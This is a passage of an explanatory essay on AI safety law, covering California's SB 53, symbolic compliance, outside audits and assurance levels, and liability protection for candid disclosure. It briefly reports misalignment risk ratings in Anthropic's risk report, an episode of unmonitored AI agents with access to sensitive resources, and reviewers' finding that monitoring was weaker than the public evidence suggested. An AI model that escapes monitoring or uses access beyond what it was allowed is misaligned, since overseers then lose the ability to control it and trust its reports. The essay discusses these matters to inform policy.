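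McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^25 could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient. If that is right, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, though a company with an established compliance staff can handle the extra work more easily.

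The more serious advantage for large companies is that the laws require little of a framework's substance. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, argues that SB 53 allows a developer to write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Companies therefore keep control of the decisions that matter commercially, including when to release a model.

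### Do companies write less once the law applies?

Companies have a reason to keep legally required documents short and vague, because any sentence in them can become evidence in a lawsuit. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers mostly at Stanford, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The drop is only loosely consistent with that incentive, because the 2025 edition also added new indicators, assessed several secretive companies for the first time, and was published before SB 53 took effect.

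Anthropic's documents are evidence against the prediction. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a newsletter commentary by Mowshowitz, also discusses an episode in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only to satisfy SB 53 could have published far less. Anthropic's system cards have not shrunk to the legal minimum either.

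Anthropic is unusually open, however. It received the highest grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, a B+, while xAI received a D and DeepSeek a D-. Anthropic's candour is therefore weak evidence of how other companies will behave.

Even Anthropic's public documents leave out important evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

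Anthropic said it made those later cuts to remove information that could help other developers move faster. If so, the problem is commercial secrecy more than fear of lawsuits, and protecting companies from liability would not solve it.

### When paperwork replaces safety

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but was vague about what compliance involved. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, and it meant that employers had in effect helped to set the legal standard they were judged by.

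Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling the work. Managers then put their effort into whatever an auditor can check. PIP's notified body had records of an approved silicone while the factory used a different one.

AI laws are vulnerable to both problems because the duties are vague and the documents are much easier to examine than the models. xAI's thresholds look like symbolic compliance because they have no procedure attached. If a court accepted such a framework as proof of reasonable care, the document would give the company legal protection even though it had little influence on the company's conduct.

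In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's long, careful report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

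But a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to invite that criticism. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers relied solely on the internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight."

### State standards and outside audits

A state can respond to weak frameworks by setting minimum standards itself, as California's November 2026 proposals would do. ARI suggests that agencies build such standards from the best of what companies already promise. Minimum standards would stop a company from satisfying the law with an empty framework, but officials would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither companies nor researchers have managed to define that in measurable terms. Agencies would also need to hire experts who can earn much more at the companies.

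Officials could start with rules about who makes decisions, since those depend less on unsettled science. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. A state could require each company to name a person with that power and to record every time someone overrules them. This rule would cost little, but it would not tell that person when to halt a release.

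Another weakness is that no one systematically checks whether companies do what they wrote. Outside audits would help, but they vary greatly in how much they can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
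| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 might therefore miss a determined fraud, but it could still find honest mistakes, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifier or a threshold that nobody at the company acts on.

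Some developers already allow more scrutiny than any American law requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff members company hardware, workspace, and almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

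The redactions in METR's November assessment show that giving evaluators better access does not necessarily give the public better information. An agency could partly make up for this by reading the full report in confidence, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, but citizens would then have to trust the agency.

Outside reviews can also get a company to correct its documents. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February report. One dealt with the report as it stood, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. This sort of exchange would be more useful than an annual audit that only recorded whether the company had complied, although an auditor who helps to improve a document may be less willing to criticise it later.

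The main difficulties with audits are finding qualified staff and keeping auditors independent. A shortage of assessors helped to halt the outside checks on US defence suppliers, and far fewer people can judge a biological weapons test than a password policy. The developer also usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain work from such rules. The proposals may still be right, but legislators should get cost estimates from people who don't stand to gain.

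### Revision, expiry dates and protection for candour

California already has a form of scheduled revision. SB 53 requires a state agency to report every year on whether the law's key definitions need changing, and the disclosures about computing power are an obvious topic for that report. But only legislators can change the definitions. ARI considers this tolerable in a state that passes hundreds of bills a year and much riskier in Congress, where an update can take years even when everyone agrees it is necessary.

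A promise to review a text is weak unless a missed review has consequences. The PCAOB's interim standards, for example, stayed in force for a long time. Legislators could instead let an agency adjust the threshold within set limits, but that would give developers less certainty and increase the risk that a new administration will quietly loosen the rule.

An expiry date forces a decision, but it also favors those who want no law. Developers that opposed SB 53 could end it just by delaying its renewal. It would be safer to make the duty permanent and let only the compute threshold expire. For example, the threshold could fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations after two years unless the agency published reasons for keeping it at 10^26. Companies that wanted the higher threshold would then have to supply the evidence.

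Audit findings need to expire too. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Continuous monitoring would keep conclusions current, but it costs more than an annual audit and requires the company to give outsiders ongoing access to its systems.

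Protection for candid disclosure is the hardest remedy to design. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Companies might want similar protection for their own reports. A law could reduce the penalty if a developer found and promptly reported a fault, such as a broken classifier, but still let anyone harmed by the fault sue.

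That would give companies less reason to hide what they find, but they would still have some, because the report could help a plaintiff. Legislators could go further and bar plaintiffs from using such reports in court. Companies would then probably write more frankly, but people harmed by a model might lose the best evidence that its developer had known about the danger.
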